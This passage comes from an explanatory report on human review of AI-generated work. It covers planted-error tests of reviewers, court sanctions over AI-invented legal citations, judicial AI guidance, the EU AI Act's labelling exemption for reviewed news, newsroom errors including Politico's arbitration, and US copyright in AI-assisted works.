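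Other research on explanations looks more favourable. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, although the 2024 one had found no significant effect. These results can be reconciled if explanations make people accept more of the AI's answers. That would raise their average score when most answers are right, but lower their detection rate for the wrong ones. A supplier's claim that explanations make users more accurate is therefore poor evidence that they make reviewers better at finding errors.

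Telling the system to stick to the facts is cheaper than employing a reviewer, but it may not be enough. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), strict instructions to do so left fabrications in half of the outputs. The paper also cites an experiment on AI-assisted social science in which a group of unconstrained AI agents failed critically in 72% of runs, and structured human oversight restored reliability. When one stage of a process feeds the next, a person who checks between stages can catch a false statement before the system builds on it.

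### How to measure a detection rate

To test its own reviewers with planted errors, an institution needs a few days of preparation and somebody who isn't one of the reviewers.

1. List the errors that matter, such as a wrong dose, an invented quotation or a missing warning, and decide what counts as fixing each one.
2. Take items that specialists have confirmed are sound, and plant one error in each. (If an item has several, the first one a reviewer finds will put her on guard.) Keep some items clean.
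3. Have a second specialist confirm that each planted error is realistic and really is an error.
4. Mix the items into ordinary work a few at a time, with the usual sources and the usual deadlines. Tell reviewers that this happens, but not when, and make sure that no planted item can go out.
5. Record separately the errors that reviewers fixed, the ones they noticed but repaired badly, the ones they missed, and the sound passages they spoiled.

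*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* used similar safeguards to test software. A trainee radiologist inserted errors into 100 reports, and fully qualified colleagues decided together which to keep, leaving 397. The researchers also included 20 reports without errors to check for false alarms.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who fixes 14 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate from 48% to 85%. If the reviewer fixes 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%. An office with five reviewers can reach 100 planted errors by giving each reviewer 20, as long as it uses the result as a rate for the team and doesn't rank individuals by it.

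A reviewer's overall rate can also hide a weakness with one type of error. A reviewer who fixes nine of ten wrong facts but only three of ten omissions has an overall rate of 60%, but nobody should rely on her to notice that a leaflet lacks its warning about chest pain. A checklist of required contents might help her more than extra time, and the office can find out by repeating the test with the checklist.

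An office can also estimate a reviewer's detection rate from real errors, without planting any. Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 letters without consulting each other. The first finds 20 faulty letters and the second finds 15, with ten letters on both lists. The first reviewer caught ten of the 15 that her colleague found, so her estimated detection rate is about 67%. This works only if the two miss errors independently. If both overlook the same kind of fault, it appears on neither list and the estimate is too high. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven deletions, so comparing lists would not have revealed them. Litvak knew about them only because he had made them.

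## Courts and lawyers

Lawyers and judges both sign documents that AI may have drafted, but their signatures mean different things. A lawyer who signs a brief, the written argument she files with a court, vouches for what it says about the law and the facts, so she can do her duty by checking a generated draft thoroughly enough. A judge who signs a judgment must have decided something about the people in the case, which he may not have done even if he checked every line of a generated draft and found nothing wrong.

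### How an invented case gets into a brief

Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer, represented herself in a racial discrimination suit against Frontier Airlines. In an account quoted by Colorado Politics (2026), she said she made an argument and asked ChatGPT for a supporting decision from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, and it returned a name that sounded like a Tenth Circuit case. Seven of the cases she cited did not exist. The Tenth Circuit rejected her appeal and sanctioned her in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines, Inc.*

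American case citations are easy to imitate because they follow a strict pattern. For example, "28 F.4th 742" means page 742 of volume 28 in the fourth series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints appeals court decisions. A language model can produce a plausible name, volume and page for a case that does not exist. The risk is higher when a user asks for a case that supports a particular argument, because there may be no such case.

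A lawyer in a hurry may miss an invented case or quotation. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a law firm partner used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", and the motion included quotations that didn't exist. The other side may not notice either. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a fee dispute in Mississippi in which both sides filed invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years.

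Anyone with a legal database can expose an invented case by looking it up. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, warned that "inaccuracies", where the case is real but doesn't support the claim, may be more dangerous in the long run. The court cited tests from 2024 in which two specialist legal research tools gave fabricated or inaccurate answers to 17% and 33% of queries. A common mistake was to present an argument the court had rejected as its ruling. Newer tools may do better, but the court knew of no more recent independent figures.

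Checking that a brief describes its cases accurately takes much longer than checking that the cases exist. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Confirming that they exist, at a minute and a half each, takes 45 minutes. Reading the relevant part of each, at 15 minutes a case, takes seven and a half hours. *When the Robot Lies*, in The National Law Review, describes an error that the quicker check would have missed. Antonio Miller, who was suing Colorado's tax authority without a lawyer, cited a case for the opposite of what the court had decided. The judge struck out the document and refused to let him file a corrected one.

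Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant, tracks court cases around the world that involve invented citations. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin has found fewer such cases in 2026 and attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models. Both explanations are plausible, but his count can include only the errors that somebody noticed. If newer models invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the count could fall while the number of misleading briefs stayed the same.

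### Signing what someone else wrote

*LNU v. Blanche* began with an asylum case. Sethi Law Group, a California firm, had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments in its briefs. Mike Singh Sethi signed the briefs, and his colleague William Rounds appeared in court. They said that the firm prohibited AI and required the graduates to check their own citations. Neither lawyer normally rechecked the citations.

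The opening brief cited two cases that don't exist, and the government's lawyers did not point this out. Rounds noticed while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to replace the two cases with real ones that had similar names, and called the originals typographical errors. The replacements didn't support his points. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, but conceded a few minutes later that it was possible. Both men eventually accepted that AI was probably the source of the fake cases.

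The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer breaks the rules when he signs and files a false citation, whether a machine or a person made it up. It did not punish the lawyers for using AI. By signing, a lawyer attests that he has reviewed the document and is responsible for its accuracy, so he must read the authorities it cites. Sethi therefore could not rely on the graduates' checks or on the firm's ban.

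Each lawyer had to pay $2,500 and lost the right to practise before the court for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI, and certify that the citations are real. The court said it might have been more lenient if the sanctioned lawyers had admitted the likely cause at once.

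The clients had already won this stage of their case when the court imposed these penalties, so the false citations hadn't cost them the result. The six-month suspension therefore suggests that there are reasons for checking beyond preventing harm to clients. The court was also concerned that judges must be able to believe what lawyers tell them, and that lawyers should answer truthfully when asked where a citation came from.

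Other courts have punished lawyers for failing to check a colleague's draft. In a patent dispute, the federal District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos had broken Rule 11, which requires anyone who signs a federal court filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that four of them were fined a total of $12,000. One had used ChatGPT, and the other three had signed without checking. In a different case, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact.

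Lawyers can't escape responsibility by assigning the check to someone else, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) shows. A lawyer in that defamation case drafted a brief with AI and left his co-counsel to check the citations, nearly 30 of which were defective. The judge ordered him and his firm to pay $3,000 and the co-counsel to pay another $3,000. After the trial, he filed a brief that twice described a trial court's decision as an appeals court's and cited it for something that isn't in it. He said he had checked this brief himself and used no AI except the research service Westlaw. The judge doubted that human error was the whole explanation.

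These lawyers had access to the cases and could have refused to sign, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. If a partner adds a junior lawyer's name to a brief an hour before the deadline, the junior has a better excuse, and a court that fines everyone named on the signature page equally may be treating the junior unfairly.

### The Tenth Circuit's certificate

On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit published an amended Rule 46.5, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Keckley (2026), in *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules*, reports that no federal appeals court had adopted such a rule before. It applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), a law firm's commentary that quotes part of the rule, explains that anyone who signs a filing certifies that a human being has independently verified four things:

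- The cited authorities exist.
- The quotations and citations are accurate.
- Each authority supports the point for which the filing cites it.
- The document complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

If the certificate is false, the court can treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike out the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. Henderson adds fines and payment of some of the opponent's legal fees. The court can penalize the signer, the client or both. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit (2025) had already rejected an appeal on its merits and said that it would otherwise have imposed its most severe sanction, dismissal, for misuse of AI.

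Baker Botts describes the Tenth Circuit's certificate as a statement that "a human" did the checking, which seems to let the signer rely on a colleague. The Ninth Circuit expects the signer to read the cases personally. A large firm may prefer the Tenth Circuit's rule because an associate's time costs less than a partner's, but the partner who signs is still responsible for a check she did not see.

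In September, the court proposed a certificate only for documents prepared with generative AI. The final rule covers every filing, and the certificate has the same force whether or not anyone used AI. This change removed the question, raised in The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards*, of whether using AI only to fix grammar would trigger the duty.

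### Whether lawyers need a special certificate

Lawyers already promise accuracy when they sign a filing, so some courts see no need for a separate promise about AI. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, proposed such a promise in November 2023. The draft text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that someone had reviewed everything it generated. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers of their existing duties. In February 2026 it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for filing an unchecked AI-drafted brief and being evasive about it.

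The National Law Review reports that the Fifth Circuit's own notice cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals instead of the rule on lawyers' discipline, and that the court later corrected the error. Nothing suggests that AI was to blame, but anyone who had looked up the cited rule would have seen the mistake.

The same commentary argues in favour of the Tenth Circuit's approach that a list of specific checks shows people what "reasonable inquiry" involves. Such a list is most useful to someone without a lawyer, who may not know that asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer isn't a check. The commentary concedes that nobody has shown that such instructions improve compliance.

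Certificates have failed in individual cases. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research USA* (E.D. Okla. 2025), lawyers filed a series of unverified documents with a court that already had guidelines on disclosing and certifying AI use. The Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* reports an allegation that a California lawyer cited a nonexistent case and falsely certified that he had verified it. These cases don't show how often having to sign a certificate led lawyers to check their citations, because lawyers who file accurate briefs don't appear in disciplinary reports.

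A rule that requires lawyers to certify that someone has read each cited case catches more than a rule that requires them to disclose AI use. If the Ninth Circuit had required Sethi to disclose any use of AI, he could have pointed to his firm's ban and said there was none. To certify that someone had read each case, he would have had to find out whether anyone had, or lie. Requiring verification also covers mistakes that people make without AI.

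The Supreme Court of Texas has provisionally approved a narrower rule, according to Baker Botts. A lawyer who signs a filing would certify that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, but not that each authority supports the argument. This rule is easier to enforce because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a case stands for. However, a lawyer could comply with it and still cite a real case that is irrelevant to her argument.

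One of the heaviest penalties is to treat an argument as abandoned, but the client may then lose a good claim because of the lawyer's carelessness. A fine falls on the lawyer, who could have prevented the error. Striking out an argument makes more sense when the client wrote the document himself or when no real authority supports the argument.

### Where future reviewers come from

All of these rules depend on the lawyer's ability to recognise a bad argument. In September 2026 Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, questioned whether lawyers will keep that ability. His order in *Hill v. Foundation Media* followed a copyright case in which he had asked the defendant's lead lawyer whether unchecked AI use had produced certain quotations and a citation. He imposed no sanction and hoped that the lawyer mainly responsible would not suffer for it. But he warned that relying too much on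 AI may stunt young lawyers' development and eventually harm clients. He suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft, and cautioned clients against demanding AI drafts merely to save money.

*AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), a commentary on the order by the law firm Duane Morris, points out that the risk is circular because a firm relies on a human reviewer to catch convincing errors while AI takes over the work that would have taught her to recognise them.

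A generated brief for a tenant facing eviction might cite five real cases, quote them accurately and describe them fairly, but omit a sixth from last year in which the same court ruled for the landlord. Checking the five citations would not reveal the omission. A lawyer who has spent weeks researching evictions would probably notice it, and could address the missing case before the landlord's lawyer raises it.

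Subramanian gave no evidence for his warning, and his order does not require anyone to draft without AI. Young lawyers might also learn a lot by checking AI drafts. If they read all 30 cases in a brief, as the Ninth Circuit requires of whoever signs it, they will know more law than a junior who copied citations from an old brief. But they will get little practice in finding cases the AI missed, because they will have read only the ones it selected.

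Duane Morris suggests dividing the work by its purpose. Tasks that teach a junior to identify issues and choose authorities need more human effort at the start, while AI can do more of the routine work that someone can check mechanically. A firm could have a junior research an eviction case first, then generate a draft and ask her to explain each difference from her own work. This takes longer than generating the draft alone, and a client may object to paying for it. The firm has reason to bear some of the cost because in ten years it will need partners who can review drafts.

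### Judges' mistakes

Judges have made the same errors as lawyers. Straight Arrow News reports that two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued faulty rulings in 2025 after failing to verify AI output. Both withdrew their rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, they explained that a law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity and an intern in Neals's had used ChatGPT.

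As with Sethi's briefs, the person who signed was not the person who had used AI. In *Judges On AI* (Matthewman, 2026), a judge considers how to vet staff use of AI so that invented citations don't end up in a court's decisions. A judge's error can do more damage than a lawyer's because a judge's order takes effect at once. The other side and the court can catch a false citation in a brief, but one in a judgment may stand until someone appeals, and other lawyers may rely on it in the meantime.

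A second reader could have caught these errors. But a judgment with accurate citations can still raise the question of who made the decision, which Colombia's Constitutional Court considered in judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. He put legal questions about the case to ChatGPT and included its answers in his judgment. The court held that he had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached his decision before he consulted the system, so AI had not replaced him. It connected this to the right to have one's case decided by a lawfully appointed judge, and said AI must not take the place of human reasoning. It also told the body that administers Colombia's courts to produce guidelines.

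### What the guidance asks of judges

Official guidance on judges' use of AI gives several reasons for human control, and the emphasis varies.

The guidance for judges in England and Wales, which the judiciary revised in October 2025, concentrates on accuracy and confidentiality, with the broader aim of protecting the integrity of the administration of justice. It holds judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for legal research that the judge can't verify independently. Judges don't generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so the parties may never learn that a judge used AI.

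Brazil's National Council of Justice emphasizes fundamental rights, due process and the judge's independence. Its Resolution 615 of 2025 allows judges to use generative AI as support, including for drafting, but forbids them to let it decide cases by itself. The judge must interpret, verify and revise its output, and remains fully responsible for the decision. The judge may mention the use of AI in the judgment but does not have to.

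UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, published non-binding guidelines for courts in 2025, based on human rights, including the right to a fair trial. The guidelines call for human oversight, transparency and ways for people to contest the use of AI.

Accuracy alone can't justify all of these rules. If a system made fewer legal mistakes than judges, accuracy would favor letting it decide. But a government or company that supplied the system could undermine judicial independence by changing its instructions, which could influence thousands of cases. Parties also have a right to a hearing before a judge who can be persuaded. Susienka would add that the judge owes the defendant recognition respect, which no system can show on the judge's behalf.

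### Whether a judge may adopt a generated draft

People disagree about whether a judge may ask an AI system to write the whole judgment, then sign it after reading it carefully and agreeing with it. Few would object to a judge who decides a case and then has AI correct her grammar.

Judges have never written every word of their rulings themselves. Law clerks draft many opinions in American courts, and trial judges sometimes adopt findings written by the winning side's lawyers. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such findings word for word, but it held that the findings are still the court's own. If a judge may adopt the work of a lawyer whose client wants to win, it seems odd to forbid her to adopt a draft from an AI system with no stake in the case. Brazil's rules come close to this position, provided that the judge actually verifies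 and revises the text.

A judge can ask a clerk why he omitted a witness, and the clerk can tell her what he thought when he read the testimony, but she can't rely on a language model's explanation of an omission. She can also compare both sides' proposed findings, whereas a generated draft may come with no opposing version.

A draft can also sway its reader, as wrong ratings swayed even experienced radiologists. A judge who reads twelve persuasive pages in favour of eviction before forming a view may sincerely agree with a conclusion she would not have reached herself.

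The Colombian court's reasoning suggests a useful test: whether the judge had decided the case before she saw the generated text. This is stricter than asking whether she read the draft, and it puts her effort where it is most likely to affect the result. It may be too strict when only one outcome is possible, as with an appeal filed a month after the deadline, where reading the file and the draft is enough. A judge who signs generated judgments without really considering them, however, may have made no decision, and in Europe someone could try to challenge the result as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

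The test is hard for outsiders to apply because a judge's deliberations are normally secret, but a judge can apply it herself if she notes the outcome and her main reasons before generating a draft. If she noted only that a tenant's receipts were missing, and the draft rejects the tenant's evidence as inconsistent about a date, she has to delete that sentence or return to the transcript and decide whether she agrees with it. Otherwise, the tenant would be appealing against a reason that played no part in the judge's decision to evict.

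## News, music and film

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to tell readers when they have used it to generate or alter a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site can therefore either label an AI-generated article that nobody has read, or have somebody check it and take editorial responsibility for it.

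### What counts as review of a text

In guidelines approved on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any cultural development that people might debate. Under the guidelines, a newspaper's AI summary of its own reporter's story about a town council and an AI-generated storm warning on a weather institute's social media page each need a label or a review, but an AI-generated fantasy novel needs neither.

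The guidelines also exclude news summaries that a chatbot writes for a single user at that user's request. The *New York Times* is testing search summaries that no editor sees before the reader does, and these might be excluded for the same reason if the software writes a new one each time. The exclusion is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, because a false summary misleads its reader even if no one else sees it.

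Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text. They must at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. It isn't enough to correct the spelling, have a written policy, approve the article after a glance, or have a second AI system check it. One of the Commission's examples of failure is a site where one AI system writes the articles, another edits them, and a person corrects the grammar.

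Human review has to come after the software's last change. If an editor approves a 900-word article and software later cuts it to 300 words for the paper's app, the short version needs its own review or a label. One Norwegian newspaper does this in the right order, with AI shortening a story before the reporter and an editor check it.

A news site that generates more articles than its editor has time to check can publish the unchecked ones with a label. If the site has her approve them all anyway, it may lose the labelling exemption for the articles she didn't properly check.

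### What record a publisher needs

The European Commission published a voluntary code on labelling content on 10 June 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* reports. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission and the AI Board have since formally assessed the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories that want to use the exemption to have a written policy. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the organisation's review procedures and staff. News organisations that already follow professional standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures. Readers must be able to find contact details for the responsible person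 or office, for example in a website's legal information.

The code doesn't require anyone to document the review of an individual text. This saves newsrooms paperwork but makes the exemption hard to enforce. An official who suspects that nobody read an article can check the publisher's policy and staff list, but neither shows whether anyone did. A publisher would be wise to keep a short log anyway, recording the version the editor read, the sources she opened and the changes she made. Following the code isn't, by its own terms, conclusive evidence of compliance, and the log would also help the publisher answer a reader who complains.

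### Deepfakes and the lighter rule for art

Human review does not exempt a deepfake from disclosure. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the Commission's guidelines, "existing" covers anything that could plausibly exist, and there need not be any intention to deceive. In an EU city, the health department's realistic picture of a nurse and a queue at the library would probably qualify. It would probably still qualify if an editor had the blood pressure cuff moved from the man's sleeve to his bare arm, because the picture would still show a queue that never existed.

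Small technical changes, such as colour correction or noise reduction, don't usually turn a recording into a deepfake. The guidelines are stricter about news photographs, where substantial changes to the background may mislead people. Under the guidelines, publishers should also consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children and older people, who may be easier to fool.

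The code's label for pictures and video is an icon with the letters "AI". In the Commission's user tests, people understood icons better with an added word such as "modified". Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start and, where appropriate, reminders later.

Films, songs and satire fall under a lighter rule if they are evidently artistic or fictional. Their makers still have to disclose a deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film can do this in its opening credits, and an exhibition in a leaflet at the door. The guidelines apply the lighter rule to films that make living actors look younger or recreate dead ones, and to generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style. A scene with real actors in front of a generated prairie usually isn't a deepfake.

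The ordinary rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. The health department's jingle is creative, but its purpose is to tell people about blood pressure checks, so an imitation of a well-known singer would probably need a spoken disclaimer before the music. A three-second disclaimer would take up 15% of a 20-second jingle, so the department might well decide to hire the singer instead.

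The lighter rule affects only how someone discloses a deepfake. The Commission says that person must still respect data protection, copyright and people's rights over their faces and voices. A film studio that credits an AI replica of an actor may still have broken the law by making it without permission.

### Whether review lets publishers hide their use of AI

A website could generate every article with AI, pay a competent editor to check them all, and never tell readers that AI wrote them. Critics might call this hiding and cite the code, which says that labels are meant to inform people about the artificial origin of content, not its trustworthiness. A review may make an article more trustworthy, but it doesn't change where the article came from. By that reasoning, readers of reviewed articles have as much claim to a label as readers of unreviewed ones.

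Publishers can reply that readers trust even accurate work less when it carries an AI label. In an American experiment, *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed people news stories that AI had written. On average, people trusted the labeled stories less, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate or less fair. If publishers had to label reviewed articles too, they would lose this trust whether or not they reviewed an article, and would have less reason to pay for the review.

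But the same experiment found that listing a story's sources largely removed the loss of trust. A publisher could disclose its use of AI, list its sources and keep most of its readers' trust. The exemption is easier to defend for a summary of council minutes, which readers mainly want to be correct, than for a restaurant review or a column about losing a parent. Readers assume that the reviewer ate the meal and the columnist lost a parent, which isn't true of AI-generated text even if an editor has checked the facts.

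AI companies may also make it harder to conceal generated text. A separate part of Article 50 requires them to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, whether or not an editor later reviews it. *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026) carries a column by Tamsin Mackay, a public relations writer who offers AI content services. She says that some Claude models now add an invisible watermark to text, which can survive copying and editing. She adds that the watermark shows only that the model was involved at some point, so it can't distinguish an article that Claude wrote from one that a person heavily rewrote. According to the code, watermarks are often unreliable in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

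### A stricter proposal and three newsroom policies

Parliamentarians at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, want to remove the choice between reviewing and labelling. A draft resolution in Karamanli's *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) asks governments to ensure that content generated or substantially modified by AI is published only after "effective human verification" and with a clearly identified person or organisation taking editorial responsibility. The Turkish news report *AKPM, OECD ülkeleriyle yapay zekada insan merkezli önergeyi 59 oyla kabul etti* says that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, joined for the debate by members of other parliaments, has since adopted the resolution, which doesn't bind governments, by 59 votes with one abstention.

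The draft's wording would cover images and music as well as text. Taken literally, it would forbid automatic earthquake alerts, unless verification includes approving the message in advance, as a city might do for flood warnings.

Many newsrooms had rules long before August. The Associated Press, a news agency, issued standards in 2023 that tell staff to treat anything a generative tool produces as unvetted source material and forbid them to use generative AI to add or remove elements in news photographs, video or audio. The *Guardian* said the same year that it would include significant generated elements in a piece only with a specific benefit, human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission, and that it would tell readers. *Wired* said it would not publish generated text unless the use of AI was the point of the story.

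These policies place the check at different times. The agency's reporter has to verify the tool's output before relying on it, while the *Guardian*'s senior editor can ask why a piece needs AI before it is used. *Wired*'s rule removes the need to review generated text, provided its editors know which text is generated.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines*, people from news organisations agreed that newsrooms need training and some form of oversight as well as a written policy. Jane Barrett of Reuters added that publishers have to keep reviewing their policies because AI changes so fast.

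### Where newsroom review broke down

Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list for Press Gazette, *AI journalism mistakes*. One entry is a quotation that the *New York Times* attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition. He had not said the words, which were an AI-generated summary of his views.

An editor who followed Canadian politics might have found the quotation believable, because it summarised what Poilievre thinks. Her knowledge would have helped her spot an opinion he did not hold, but to find out that he had not said these words, someone had to check a recording or transcript. The agency's rule about unvetted source material would have required that check.

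The non-profit *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist. It said it noticed nothing suspicious until the supposed writer sent an invoice under a different name. *Wired* had caught a fake freelancer called Margaux Blanchard the same way in 2025, after publishing her story. *Wired*'s ban on generated text hadn't helped, because its editors thought a person had written the piece.

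An opinion column may contain few facts to check, so a careful edit could easily have found nothing wrong. But nobody checked the writer, and nobody could have told a reader why the columnist believed what she wrote. Editors can guard against this by holding a video call with a new contributor and phoning someone she claims to have interviewed, which takes less time than retracting a story.

Tobitt also lists the Australian site Crikey, which removed a series of articles because a real writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, against its strict policy. If Crikey were concerned only about errors, it would have had no reason to remove accurate articles. A promise to readers about who does the writing can justify removing them, but a site that makes such a promise needs a way to check whether its writers keep it.

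### How oversight became a labour question at Politico

A union contract can give journalists a right to human oversight of AI. The union at Politico, the American political news site, won such a clause in its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), managers must give 60 days' notice and negotiate in good faith before they introduce AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

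In the summer of 2024, Politico used AI to publish live summaries of the Democratic National Convention, and it later did the same for the vice-presidential debate. It also offered paying subscribers a "Report-Builder", which produced 500-word policy reports that cited its journalists' articles. The union filed grievances that August, and the dispute went to an arbitrator, a private judge both sides agree to accept.

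Managers argued that the tools were experiments and that the newsroom's standards didn't apply to them. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays Nieman Lab's report on the hearing. The deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, accepted that he wouldn't publish some of the Report-Builder's faulty output as articles. But he said the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product staff and engineers had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output.

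If that argument had succeeded, the lack of review would have been accepted as a reason not to require it. Subscribers saw Politico's name on the reports and its journalists' names in the citations, and had no reason to care which department ran the software.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. By the union's account, he found that the live summaries had appeared near the top of the homepage without human editing, and that Politico had left their errors uncorrected. The reports contained "glaring errors" and had received no editorial review. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, in a statement printed in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025). NewsGuild's *POLITICO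 agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back the live summaries.

Politico's contract with its journalists required more than Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act would have. In Europe, Politico could have published the summaries without human review if it labelled them as AI-generated. The reports might not have needed a label if each was available only to the subscriber who had requested it. A subscriber misled by a report could cancel, but the journalists could take the company to arbitration.

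Journalists' interests overlap with readers' interests but aren't identical. A false report that cites a journalist misleads readers and damages her reputation. But Politico's union contract also required notice and negotiation, so Politico would have broken it by introducing even a perfectly accurate tool without warning if the tool could have cost people their jobs. The union might oppose such a tool even if readers would benefit from it.

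Contracts protect only the journalists they cover. About one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and another 41% said they would join if they could, according to a survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review. In its resolution, the Council of Europe asks media organisations and journalists' representatives to negotiate agreements on verification, labelling, permitted uses of AI and job protection.

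### Approving a work is not the same as creating it

An editor's review of an AI-generated article can exempt a European publisher from labelling it, but it doesn't make the editor the article's author under American copyright law. If the editor only confirmed the facts and approved the text, the publisher probably owns no copyright in the prose. A rival site could then copy the article word for word, and the publisher would have to rely on some other law to stop it.

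American courts require a human author for copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The court pointed out that the Copyright Act bases the length of protection on the author's life and provides for the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

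The ruling doesn't prevent people from copyrighting works they create with AI's help. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this because he had not properly raised it with the Copyright Office. It therefore didn't decide how much a person has to contribute.

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output of current systems to count as its authors. To illustrate, it asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was long, but it didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the picture included an unrequested human hand. The user supplied an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system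 filled in the details.

In the Office's view, revising the prompt doesn't change this. Each attempt is like another roll of the dice, and someone who stops at a picture she likes has accepted the system's version of her idea. An approver who rejects 99 pictures out of 100 does much the same. She may have excellent taste, but she hasn't determined what the hundredth picture looks like.

The US Copyright Office distinguishes choosing one of 100 generated pictures from choosing one of 100 photographs, because a photographer controls the framing, the light and the moment, so each photograph already contains her choices. This reasoning works for a studio portrait but is less convincing for a hidden camera triggered by passing animals, although someone still chose where to point it. Other countries may apply a different standard. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a generated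 picture because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings.

American law protects three kinds of human contribution to a work made with AI:

- A person's own material remains protected if people can perceive it in the output. If a songwriter writes the lyrics and has AI compose the tune, she owns the lyrics but not the tune.
- Copyright can cover a creative selection and arrangement of generated parts, such as the order of the pictures in a comic book.
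- It can also cover creative changes that a person makes to the output.

Two pictures show that, for copyright, effort matters less than what the person controls. Jason Allen said he used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the generated parts from his claim. In 2025 the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had chosen regions of an image and had the system replace them about 35 times. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts, but not the individual generated pieces.

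The US Copyright Office says that generated special effects or backgrounds don't prevent copyright in a whole film, though the effects themselves may not be protected. A studio can stop people from copying its film, but perhaps not from reusing a fully generated dragon that appears in it. Similarly, if a health department hires an agency to make a jingle, and the agency types a description of the tune and accepts the output, the contract can't give the department US copyright in the melody, because none exists.

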